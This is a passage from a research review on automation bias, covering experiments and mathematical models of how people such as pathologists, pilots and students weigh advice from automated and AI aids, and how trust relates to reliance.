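| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure modestly increased experts' reliance on the AI but did not change how often they abandoned a correct classification. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made automation bias more severe but not more common. The finding on frequency is uncertain because each condition had only 19 cases, and the finding on severity is uncertain because errors varied widely within each group. But a small increase in reliance fits the adjustment theory and is roughly what Shaw and Nave found when they put chatbot users under a time limit.

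More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four levels of experience, or 0.18 between those with under five years and those with over 15. Experienced pathologists are therefore less vulnerable to a bad estimate, but they may also make less use of a good one.

Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, though this result was borderline. Those who were more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI leads people to follow it. It seems at least as likely that following the AI reassures people, because experts who adopt its estimate can take comfort in agreeing with it.

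### Advice that matches one's own mistake

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports what one already believes. It resembles anchoring, except that people hold on to their own first judgement instead of the aid's. The two biases should have different effects when the aid is wrong. Anchoring on its recommendation should pull people away from correct judgements, whereas confirmation bias should make them tend to reject the recommendation if it contradicts them and accept it if it repeats their own error.

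Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this pattern in what was apparently the same group of 28 experts. They selected judgements in which the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five percentage points off. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, and the expert's own had 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's estimate and 0.47 for the expert's.

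This is suggestive, but the weights are hard to trust. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell statistically which one the final answer came from. The researchers also required the errors to be in the same direction only when the estimates were close, so the close and distant cases differ in more than distance. They did avoid a simpler problem, which is that final estimates will be further from the AI's when the first estimates were further away, even if people always give its advice the same weight.

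They expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias by making people rely more on their existing beliefs. Instead, it seemed to weaken confirmation bias while increasing reliance on the AI overall. Hurried experts may have accepted the AI's estimate whether or not it fitted their own view, or they may have forgotten that view, which they had formed two weeks earlier.

Confirmation bias matters for automation bias mostly because it limits what an aid can correct. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI agreed with a doctor's wrong judgement, almost none of the doctors changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. The AI did not cause those mistakes, although someone counting commission errors would attribute them to it. The doctors did lose the benefit of a second opinion. It is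 reasonable to become more confident when a second source agrees, unless that source tends to make the same mistakes.

### False diagnoses and other wrong categories

Anchoring theories apply most naturally to numerical advice, where a person can settle on an estimate between 40% and 80%. Many aids instead give a category, such as "engine fire" or "no engine fire", with no intermediate value to adjust to.

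Anchoring can be extended by supposing that a person has a number in mind, such as the probability of a disease, and acts when it passes a threshold. The aid's diagnosis would raise that probability and change the decision if the probability then passed the threshold. The pathology study's 25% cut-off worked this way. If this holds generally, anchoring should mislead people mainly in borderline cases, and a false diagnosis should have little effect when the evidence against it is strong.

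Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* that irrelevant anchors had large effects on the risks that doctors and patients estimated, but their treatment choices did not differ between high and low anchors. The shifted estimates may not have crossed anyone's threshold for treatment. Or people may choose treatments without consulting their estimate of the risk, in which case anchoring would explain few wrong decisions. Unlike an irrelevant number, an aid that proposes a diagnosis or a treatment influences the choice directly. The result is therefore better evidence against anchoring as the explanation for people following wrong recommendations than against such errors occurring.

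Selective accessibility extends to categories more easily. Reading "pneumonia" can bring to mind findings that fit pneumonia, just as reading "70%" can bring to mind evidence for a high number. The theory predicts that people will examine the case and still reach the aid's diagnosis because they mainly notice or remember what supports it. An aid that shows its diagnosis only after the person has made one cannot shape their first search for evidence.

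Suggested categories can shift people's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, either listed under the text or already highlighted among the options. The suggestions significantly changed the overall distribution of labels, bringing it closer to the model's. The model's measured performance also rose when the researchers judged it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

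People who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. On the main set of excerpts, they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for people working alone, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They did no worse on questions checking that they understood the task. That suggests most of them were still reading the excerpts rather than relying on the suggestions alone. The labels were also a matter of interpretation, so adopting a suggested one was not necessarily a mistake, and some suggestions may have pointed out a theme the person had overlooked.

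Anchoring has most trouble explaining the simulated flight in which virtually every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message. If the message only partly shifted their judgement, it must still have outweighed all the other evidence for nearly all of them, and an anchor that strong produces the same behaviour as full substitution. Substitution is the better description if the pilots never checked the other fire indicators, whereas anchoring fits better if they checked them but gave them too little weight.

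## Mathematical models of using advice

Someone who gives an aid exactly the weight it deserves will still follow some of its mistakes. So to show that a person relied on an aid too much, we need to know how much weight it deserved, which we can calculate with mathematical models of decisions.

### How much weight an aid deserves

Suppose an aid and a person disagree about a question with two equally likely answers, and that their errors are independent, meaning that the aid is no more likely to fail on the cases that mislead the person. An aid that is right 90% of the time is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so its answer carries odds of 9 to 1. If the person's own evidence is right 80% of the time, it carries odds of 4 to 1 in the other direction. Bayes' rule says to divide one by the other:

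odds that the aid is right = 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, a probability of 69%

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, a person's own evidence is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and they disagree on a question with two equally likely answers. The person should follow the aid, even though that will be a mistake in 31% of such disagreements. If the person's evidence is instead right 95% of the time, the odds that the aid is right are 9 to 19, or a 32% chance (9 ÷ 19 = 0.47), and the person should overrule it. Someone who follows the aid anyway gives it too much weight, treating it as more than 95% reliable. Someone who overrules the aid on the 80% evidence gives it too little weight, treating it as less than 80% reliable.

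This calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. It applies to a single disagreement, but people also have a general readiness to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models that readiness separately from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. A neutral attitude works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and greater readiness works best when the AI is more accurate.

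### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes a decision as a comparison between noisy evidence and a cut-off. Suppose a person must say whether an image has more orange or more blue dots. Each image gives an impression of orangeness, which is stronger on average for the orange images, but the two kinds overlap. The person answers "orange" when the impression exceeds the cut-off. Two numbers describe the person:

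d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of orange images that the person calls orange, and F is the share of blue images that the person wrongly calls orange. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person can tell the two kinds apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, which is 0 for someone with no leaning and negative for someone inclined to say "orange". A person with H = 84% and F = 16% has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

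An aid's message doesn't change what the person can see, but it should change how much evidence the person demands. Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that people use one cut-off after the aid says "orange" and another after it says "blue". *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement to a later experiment, gives the ideal position as

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where p is the probability that the image is orange, given the aid's message. The more reliable the aid, the further the cut-off should move. It should also move further when d′ is low, because a person who sees poorly has more to gain from the aid.

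### People who would have done better by copying

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested this with the dot images. They analysed the results of 108 people across three experiments. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, which the researchers correctly told them was right 93% of the time. The aid's answer appeared before each image, and participants learned after each judgement whether they were right.

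People were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have done better by copying the aid every time. Bartlett and McCarley compared their performance with that of seven strategies:

| Strategy | What the person does | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal weighting | Averages own evidence with the aid's, giving more weight to the more sensitive of the two | +1.00 |
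| Equal weighting | Averages the two with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Ideal criterion shift | Moves the cut-off by the ideal amount after each message | +0.69 |
| Either is enough | Answers "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Better judge decides | Leaves every decision to the more sensitive of the two | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Accepts the aid's answer on a random 93% of images | +0.11 |
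| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest to people's overall sensitivity, but it predicts much larger shifts in the criterion than people made, so they probably weren't using it. People shifted their criterion in the right direction, by 0.54 after "orange" and 0.60 after "blue", but the ideal shift was 1.19.

We can measure how much weight people gave the aid by converting these shifts into odds. When a 93% reliable aid gives the answer "orange", an ideal judge answers "blue" only if their own evidence for blue is stronger than about 13 to 1. The participants' average cut-offs were equivalent to odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, as if the aid were right a little under 80% of the time. In the formula that Rastogi and colleagues used to define anchoring, the exponent on the AI's prediction would be about a half, whereas an anchored person's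 exponent is above 1.

If people had given the aid the weight it deserved, they would have made more commission errors. The table shows what the model implies for someone who is right 86% of the time alone, for whom the ideal shift is 1.19:

| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Errors per 100 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the aid | 14% | 14% | 14 |
| Shifts by the participants' average | 30% | 5% | 7 |
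| Shifts by the ideal amount | 54% | 1% | 5 |
| Always copies the aid | 100% | 0% | 7 |

The participants made about ten errors per 100, probably because some were less skilled or shifted much less than average. A researcher who counted only commission errors would conclude that the ideal judge was more biased than the participants.

In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People who saw the number did no better than those who didn't, and a points system in the third experiment produced no clear improvement. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored the number to save effort. But saving effort can't explain why they gave the aid too little weight, since copying its answers would have been easier and more accurate.

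#### Small shifts or occasional deference

People who always shifted their cut-off too little could produce the same totals as people who deferred completely on some images and ignored the aid on others. As with anchoring and full substitution, researchers could distinguish the two by showing people strong evidence against the aid's advice, because only people who shift their cut-off would then overrule the aid more often.

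The two models fitted the 2017 data about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the small-shift model because the deference model fitted only if people's rates of deference were spread evenly between never and always, which they thought implausible. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested both models at two levels of difficulty. A mixture of the two fitted best, with people sometimes shifting too little and sometimes deferring. So a person could sometimes copy the aid outright and still underuse it on average.

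### Where people underuse advice

People underuse good aids more than poor ones. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. People with the 60% aid gave it little weight, which was almost optimal. People with the better aids fell far short of optimal performance. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People seem to increase their reliance too little as an aid gets better or as they need it more.

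Underuse also appears in tasks closer to real work. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person performed closest to the least efficient strategies. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people used an aid inefficiently in security screening. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley found that changing the format of an aid's judgement made no difference to how much people depended on it.

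Teams answering questions with two AI models also erred more often by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for an AI to correct them, and switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. But when one AI backed a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of these opportunities, and when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, they misled teams more than 10% of the time.

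Some of these experiments may understate overuse because of which participants they exclude. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students sort shapes with an aid that was right 82% of the time. They excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the aid was wrong, because they judged that these students weren't engaged with the task. But these may have been the students who relied on the aid most. Relying on it that much isn't necessarily careless, since the ideal judge in the dot example also gets fewer than half of such cases right.

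The underuse in these tasks is compatible with the overuse in Skitka's simulator. Bartlett and McCarley's participants saw evidence on every trial, but it was poorer than the aid's. Skitka's students knew their gauges were always accurate, so they should never have followed the aid when it contradicted a gauge they had read. Giving advice the same moderate weight would therefore lead to underuse in the dot tasks and overuse in the simulator. Skitka's students could also choose not to read the gauges, whereas the dot experiments mostly measure how people weigh evidence they have already seen.

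### Aided decisions as a race

Signal detection theory uses only the answers people give, while evidence accumulation models also use the time people take, which provides more information about how they reached a decision. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviews the recent spread of these models from simple laboratory tasks to safety-critical decisions.

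In the version used for aided decisions, the possible answers race each other. Evidence for each answer builds up from a starting point at a steady speed, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first:

time to answer = (threshold − starting point) ÷ speed + time to take in the display and press the key

A person who wants to be careful sets high thresholds, which makes answers slower and more accurate. Clearer evidence speeds up the correct answer. A person who expects one answer can start it closer to its threshold or lower that threshold.

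Strickland, Heathcote, Loft and others have used such a model to study air traffic decisions. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, half of them alone and half with an aid that was right 90% of the time. They had eight seconds for each pair, and the aid's advice appeared beside the aircraft.

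Participants answered correctly 89% of the time without advice, 94% with correct advice and 73% with wrong advice. Correct advice did not make correct answers faster, but when participants answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds on matching trials without advice.

This pattern suggests that the advice mainly slowed the answer it opposed, which Strickland and colleagues call inhibition. If the aid correctly says "conflict", evidence for "no conflict" builds up more slowly, so the correct answer wins more often but reaches its threshold no sooner. If the aid is wrong, it slows the correct answer, which then wins less often and takes longer when it does win. The fitted model supports this explanation. In the model, advice also sped up the answer it recommended, an effect they call excitation, but much less, and it barely changed the thresholds.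 Strickland and colleagues also tested whether reading the advice gave the recommended answer a head start, as might happen if people anchored on it, and found no support for this.

Inhibition is a fairly safe way to use an imperfect aid, because slowing one answer cannot by itself produce the other, so the person still needs some evidence from the aircraft. But with strong excitation, the advice alone could bring an answer to its threshold. Participants with more excitation lost more accuracy when the aid was wrong.

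#### Did they rely on it too much?

The answer depends on what errors cost. The researchers paid for accuracy and penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting right advice. They didn't tell participants the exact figures, but did say that accepting wrong advice would cost substantially more. Signal detection theory gives the ideal results for someone as skilled as these participants:

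| Share of correct answers | When the aid was right | When the aid was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants without advice | 89% | 89% |
| Participants with advice | 94% | 73% |
| Ideal if all errors cost the same | 98% | 63% |
| Ideal under the payment scheme | 93% | 84% |

Participants followed the aid too little by the first standard, but followed its wrong advice too often by the second. The calculation assumes that people gain nothing from watching longer, so the figures are rough, but the difference between the two standards is large.

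#### More reliable aids

In *Automated decision aids* (2023), people did the same kind of task with aids that were 75% or 95% reliable. They treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser, but counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for the answer it recommended. People who counted advice as evidence more also trusted the aid more. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which people rely mostly on inhibition until the aid is more reliable than they are, and then start to use excitation.

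Of the changes these models measure, excitation comes closest to letting the recommendation replace the evidence. But a more accurate aid should also get more weight under Bayes' rule. People can give a 95% accurate aid more influence than a 75% accurate one and still give it less than its accuracy justifies.

### Which cause a parameter expresses

Each proposed cause of automation bias suggests a change in one part of the race:

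| Part of the model | Change | Causes it might express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds for both answers | Lower | Saving effort; feeling less responsible for the outcome |
| Starting point | Closer to the aid's answer | Belief that machines are usually right; anchoring |
| Speed at which the raw data favour the correct answer | Slower | Attending less to the raw data; taking in less of what one looks at |
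| Speed towards the aid's answer | Faster | Treating the recommendation as a substitute for the evidence |
| Speed towards the opposing answer | Slower | Discounting contrary evidence; looking mainly for evidence that fits |

Lowering the thresholds for both answers does not by itself favour the aid, but it increases the effect of any starting bias towards one answer, because less evidence is needed to reach a decision.

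Several causes can also produce the same change, as an experiment on X-rays illustrates. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked two groups of 46 people online to agree or disagree with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice was labelled as coming from an AI or from people, who were described as other participants in one experiment and as radiologists in the other. People responded more slowly to the AI's advice, by 90 and 47 milliseconds in the two experiments. In the model, this delay came mainly from higher thresholds, while the speed of accumulation was about the same for both sources.

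Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that people were more cautious with the AI and offer two possible reasons. People may have been less certain of the AI's accuracy, or they may have valued its advice more and so worried more about wrongly rejecting it. These attitudes are nearly opposite, but either would raise the threshold.

They also report that people started with a preference for agreeing with advice from either source. This resembles anchoring or trust, but the model measured only the distance between the starting point and the threshold, so the preference could reflect either a head start or a lower threshold. The estimates also changed with whether the advice was correct. In the second experiment, agreeing needed less evidence than disagreeing when the advice was wrong, and more when it was right. People can't know whether advice fits an X-ray before looking at it, so a preference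 formed in advance shouldn't depend on this. The estimated starting point probably included an effect that arose while people were examining the image.

Strickland and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping thresholds the same whether or not the aircraft were in conflict. But inhibition still has more than one possible cause. A person may overlook the aircraft's speeds because the aid has already indicated "no conflict", or may read them but give them too little weight. Both slow the opposing answer, so response times alone are not enough to distinguish them.

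## Believing the machine knows better

In a race model, a person who expects an aid to be right needs less evidence to choose the aid's answer. Several explanations of automation bias attribute this expectation to a belief that machines judge better than people. These explanations draw on three easily confused ideas.

The perfect automation schema is the belief, held before using a system, that automated systems perform almost without error. People who hold it often also believe that one error shows a system is broken. The machine heuristic is a rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and objective than people. It comes to mind when something signals that the source is a machine. Authority is different because it concerns the right to be obeyed, not the quality of the advice. For example, a soldier may follow an order from an officer whose judgement he thinks poor.

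The difference matters most when someone catches the aid making an error. In theory, a person with the schema will lose confidence sharply, a person using the heuristic may carry on as before because the aid is still a machine, and a person who regards the aid as an authority will follow it even when they believe it is wrong.

### What students said and what they did

In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) reported three experiments in which nearly 275 students had help from either an automated aid or a human one. The students favoured the automated aid on questionnaires, but during the task they were more likely to reject useful help from it than from the human aid.

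The researchers explained the mismatch with the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines are nearly perfect. People expect other people to make mistakes, so a human aid's error is unremarkable. A machine's error stands out and lowers their opinion of the machine more than the same error would lower their opinion of a person. The belief that makes someone prefer the machine at the start can therefore make them drop it later.

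The researchers assumed the schema to explain the gap between what students said and what they did, so the experiments do not show it directly. The students were also generally biased towards relying on themselves. Someone can think a computer is better than another student at a task and still think they are better than the computer themselves.

In 2003, Dzindolet's group had students look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Someone who knows that shadows can fool a detector can presumably attribute a mistake to a shadow, whereas someone who doesn't know may conclude that the detector is no good. But the explanation increased trust and reliance even when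 they were unwarranted, so it gave people a reason to excuse the aid's errors without making them better at judging it.

More recent experiments have not found that people forgive machines less than humans. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, gave people simulated medical X-rays and support that was perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. People trusted a supposed human expert most, an AI less and a human novice least. Their trust fell after the failures and then recovered, similarly for all three. Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, found something similar in decisions about hiring and bonuses. Participants who saw a preselection made up mostly of men, a sign of possible bias, did not judge it differently according to whether a human or an automated system had helped make it.

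Rieger and colleagues conclude that people have an "imperfect automation schema". That seems too strong, since their participants did trust the AI more than the novice. People's beliefs probably depend on which human they compare the machine with. A student has good reason to expect more of a computer than of another student, but a patient may not have good reason to expect more of it than of a consultant radiologist.

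### High expectations and all-or-none thinking

The perfect automation schema combines two beliefs, and a person can hold one without the other. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, describe them as high initial expectations and low forgiveness after a failure. Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, had already written questionnaire items for both beliefs, which they called high expectations and all-or-none thinking. In two studies, people answered the items, used imperfect automated aids and reported how much they trusted the aids.

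People's answers about high expectations and all-or-none thinking were only weakly related. Those who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid's errors, but those with higher expectations did not. Huber and colleagues suggest treating the two as separate, with all-or-none thinking as the better measure of the schema.

A worked example shows why expectations alone need not lead to a collapse of trust. Two people both expect an aid to be right about 97% of the time. The first has a graded view and treats that expectation like a record of 28 correct answers out of 29. The second has an all-or-none view and thinks there is a 95% chance that the aid works and a 5% chance that it is broken. This person expects a working aid to be right 99% of the time and a broken one 50% of the time. Both people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

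| Expected accuracy of the aid | Graded view | All-or-none view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any answers | 97% | 97% |
| After one error | 93% | 63% |
| After six more correct answers | 94% | 97% |

A broken aid is 50 times as likely as a working one to make this error, so the error cuts the second person's odds that the aid works from 19 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1. If both people can do the task with 80% accuracy by themselves, only the second should now stop following the aid. All-or-none thinking need not cause a lasting loss of trust, however. Six correct answers are enough to convince the second person that the aid works after all, provided that this person keeps comparing its answers with the truth.

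Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pop and others that fits less well with Huber's result. People screened simulated X-rays with an aid whose reliability changed partway through, and those with high expectations of automation were more sensitive to the change. Sensitivity to change can include noticing an improvement, though, so it does not by itself show that these people were unforgiving.

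### Too much trust before an error, too little after it

The schema predicts that people will over-rely on an aid until they see it fail and under-use it afterwards. *Trust in Automation*, a widely cited review (Lee and See, 2004), gives real cases of both over-reliance and under-use. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. These cases show that both errors occur, but not that one belief causes both.

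The first half of the prediction fits the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message in a simulated flight. It fits Skitka's students less well, since they underrated the aid and followed it anyway. The second half fits the students even less well, because on average they caught several of the aid's failures but still followed most of its wrong directives.

Belief in an aid might survive its errors partly because people who trust it don't look for them. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People may check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing even if the system occasionally fails. Someone who distrusts a system doesn't use it, and so may never find out that it has improved. A small difference in initial trust could lead one person to rely on a system entirely and another to do everything by hand.

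How easily people regain trust in a system depends on what it does. People who ignore an aid that marks possible targets or suggests a diagnosis still see its output, so they can tell when it is right. Operators can see how well a pump controller works only when it is switched on. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason why operators' trust does not fully recover when such a controller becomes reliable again. The double prediction should therefore hold better for automation that acts than for aids that advise, which are the kind automation bias mostly concerns.

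Even when people learn about a machine's errors, they may rely on it less but not stop. Shaw and Nave's participants still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and told after each puzzle whether they were right. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech filled a building with artificial smoke while a robot was guiding people through it. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had just seen it navigate badly. The smoke may have left them little time to think of an alternative.

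People can underuse automation without expecting it to be perfect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people underestimate imperfect aids because they expected perfection and so give each error too much weight. But they also describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people used an aid that was 75% reliable after being told it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% judged it more accurately. If disappointment were the main cause of underestimation, the group with the highest expectations should have rated the aid lowest. Instead, the inflated description seems to have offset a general tendency to underestimate the aid.

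### Cues that a machine is speaking

The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar developed the idea of the machine heuristic to explain how people judge what they read on screens. In his 2008 MAIN model, features of an interface bring a rule of thumb to mind, and people apply it instead of examining the content. The model is named after four kinds of feature: modality (such as text or video), agency (who or what the source appears to be), interactivity and navigability. The machine heuristic falls under agency. A label such as "chosen by an algorithm" might suggest that no human bias went into the choice, so the reader believes the content a little more readily.

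The steps are easiest to see in an experiment Sundar and Jinyoung Kim published in 2019. They asked 160 people to book a flight with either a machine agent or a human one, and people were more willing to give the machine their credit card details. If the cue works by triggering a belief, it should work only on people who hold that belief. The researchers found that people who more strongly believed that machines are secure and trustworthy disclosed more to the machine than other people did, but the two groups did not differ in what they disclosed to the human.

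Lee and See mention an older result in which people thought that a television set described as a specialist, for example one that showed only news, provided better content than a set described as a generalist. The label alone seems to have raised their opinion of the set.

The schema is a standing expectation about automation, which experience with a particular system should revise, whereas the heuristic is a rule that a person may hold but not use until a cue brings it to mind. The heuristic could therefore explain why someone who realistically estimates an aid's accuracy on a questionnaire still follows the aid during the task. The question would prompt a considered answer, while the message on the screen would prompt the rule. This could explain the behavior of Skitka's students, but nobody tested it on them.

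It would also be hard to test in a simulator like hers, where the aid was always plainly a machine. Every student received the same cue, so the heuristic could explain why some followed many more wrong directives than others only if students differed in how strongly they held it. Researchers therefore need to measure the belief itself. Hyun Yang and Sundar published a questionnaire that does this in 2024. Before then, researchers had often inferred the heuristic from the behaviour they wanted to explain, which is circular. Giving a card number to a booking system is quite different from trusting an aid over a gauge, so for automation bias the useful test would be whether people who score higher on the questionnaire check raw data less often or follow more wrong advice.

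### Obeying a machine

The idea that people defer to computers as authorities draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which many people kept giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. They obeyed because he was in charge, not because they thought he knew better than they did whether the other person was in pain.

People should sometimes obey automation. Airline pilots must follow a collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend, even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A pilot who obeys is following a rule made for good reasons, so it would be odd to call this a bias.

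Without such a rule, there is little evidence that people defer to a machine's authority. Following wrong advice doesn't show obedience, because a person may simply believe the advice. Stronger evidence would be someone following an aid they think is wrong. The pilots who shut down an engine and later said that the message alone was not enough come closest, but this was after the flight, and they may not have thought so at the time. When Vasconcelos and colleagues made an AI's mistakes in a maze obvious, none of the few people they tested followed them. Mazes carry no risk, so this was a poor test of obedience, but it suggests that people don't feel bound by whatever a computer tells them.

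Two results that Lee and See review also fit poorly with the idea that people obey software as they would a superior. In the first, dominant users tended to prefer software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", and submissive users preferred more tentative wording. If people did respond to software as they do to a superior, one would expect firm commands to work best on submissive people, although what people like may differ from what they obey. In the second, operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. How they believed others saw them affected whether they handed control to the person, but not whether they handed it to the automation. Concern about how they appear is a large part of why people find a human authority hard to refuse, and the operators apparently felt none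 towards the controller.

Authority is a more plausible explanation in the case of Robinette's robot, since people tend to do what an emergency guide tells them. But a guide presumably also knows the way out, so the experiment cannot separate deference to its role from belief in its knowledge. The same problem arises in most workplaces. For example, a hospital that installs a diagnostic program vouches for its accuracy and may also expect doctors to have a reason for overriding it.

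### Does trust predict checking?

If people follow machines because they believe in them, those who say they trust an aid more should rely on it more and check it less. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will further one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could lose by relying on it. In their model, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, which shape intentions and then behaviour, but other factors can intervene at each step. For example, a person may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to work without it. Lee and See therefore conclude that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

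Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected studies that measured both people's stated trust in automation and their dependence on it, meaning how often they used it or agreed with it. The average correlation was .15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in dependence. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people. Patton concludes that researchers should stop using dependence as a measure of trust, which many still do.

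A low correlation between trust and dependence is weaker evidence against the belief account than it seems. People may reach a correct recommendation on their own, and if the aid is usually right, nearly everyone agrees with it nearly all the time, which leaves little variation for trust to explain. A more relevant test for automation bias is whether people who trust the aid more also follow more of its wrong advice or skip more checks.

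Patton found a stronger link between trust and monitoring, with an average correlation of −.31. People who trusted the automation more tended to look less at it or at the data behind it. The average is fragile because it comes from only three correlations in two studies, Hergeth and colleagues' work on automated driving and an experiment by Muir and Moray. Patton left out a third study, by Pak and colleagues, in which people could open additional information before deciding whether to accept the automation's suggestion.

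| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Correlation with trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hergeth and colleagues | 35 | Monitoring, against general disposition to trust | −.25 |
| Hergeth and colleagues | 35 | Monitoring, against trust in the situation | −.27 |
| Muir and Moray | 6 | Monitoring | −.41 |
| Pak and colleagues | 45 | Opening additional information | .35 |

The two correlations from Hergeth and colleagues come from the same 35 people. With a group that size, a correlation of −.27 is compatible with a true value from about −.55 to slightly above zero. Including the study by Pak and colleagues halves the average to −.14.

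Patton excluded the study because clicking to open information and making sense of it takes much more effort than glancing at a display. That is true, but it makes the study more relevant to automation bias, because opening the evidence before accepting a suggestion is a form of verification. In Patton's table, the people who trusted the aid more opened the information more often, the reverse of what the belief account predicts. Perhaps those who found the aid useful also found its extra information useful.

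More accurate trust does not seem to protect people either. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which some people adjusted their trust more closely than others as an aid's reliability changed, but the researchers found no evidence that this predicted how well people performed or whether they caught the aid's failures.

#### Trust over time

The effect of trust may be easier to see by comparing the same people over time than by comparing different people. One person's "7 out of 10" may be another's 5, and people differ in skill, workload and caution, all of which affect reliance. Following the same people removes many of these differences. Lee and See report that a model of how operators' reliance changed from one moment to the next, in an experiment by Lee and Moray, accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation. Much of that may come from inertia, since people tend to go on doing what they were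 doing, but the difference from 2% is still striking.

Trust and dependence also change together when experimenters vary an aid's reliability, but at different rates. In *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), the published version of the review, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Patton also cites an experiment by Bowden and others in which trust and dependence rose even when the researchers changed only how reliable people thought the automation was. Because the aid's actual performance did not differ, this is some of the better evidence that belief itself affects reliance.

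Reliance could also cause trust. In 1989 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that people who depend on automation come to trust it because they want to trust what they depend on. A pilot who has to use the autopilot on a long flight would then trust it more by the end, and a questionnaire given at that point would show a link between trust and reliance even though trust had not caused the reliance.

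#### Better than whom?

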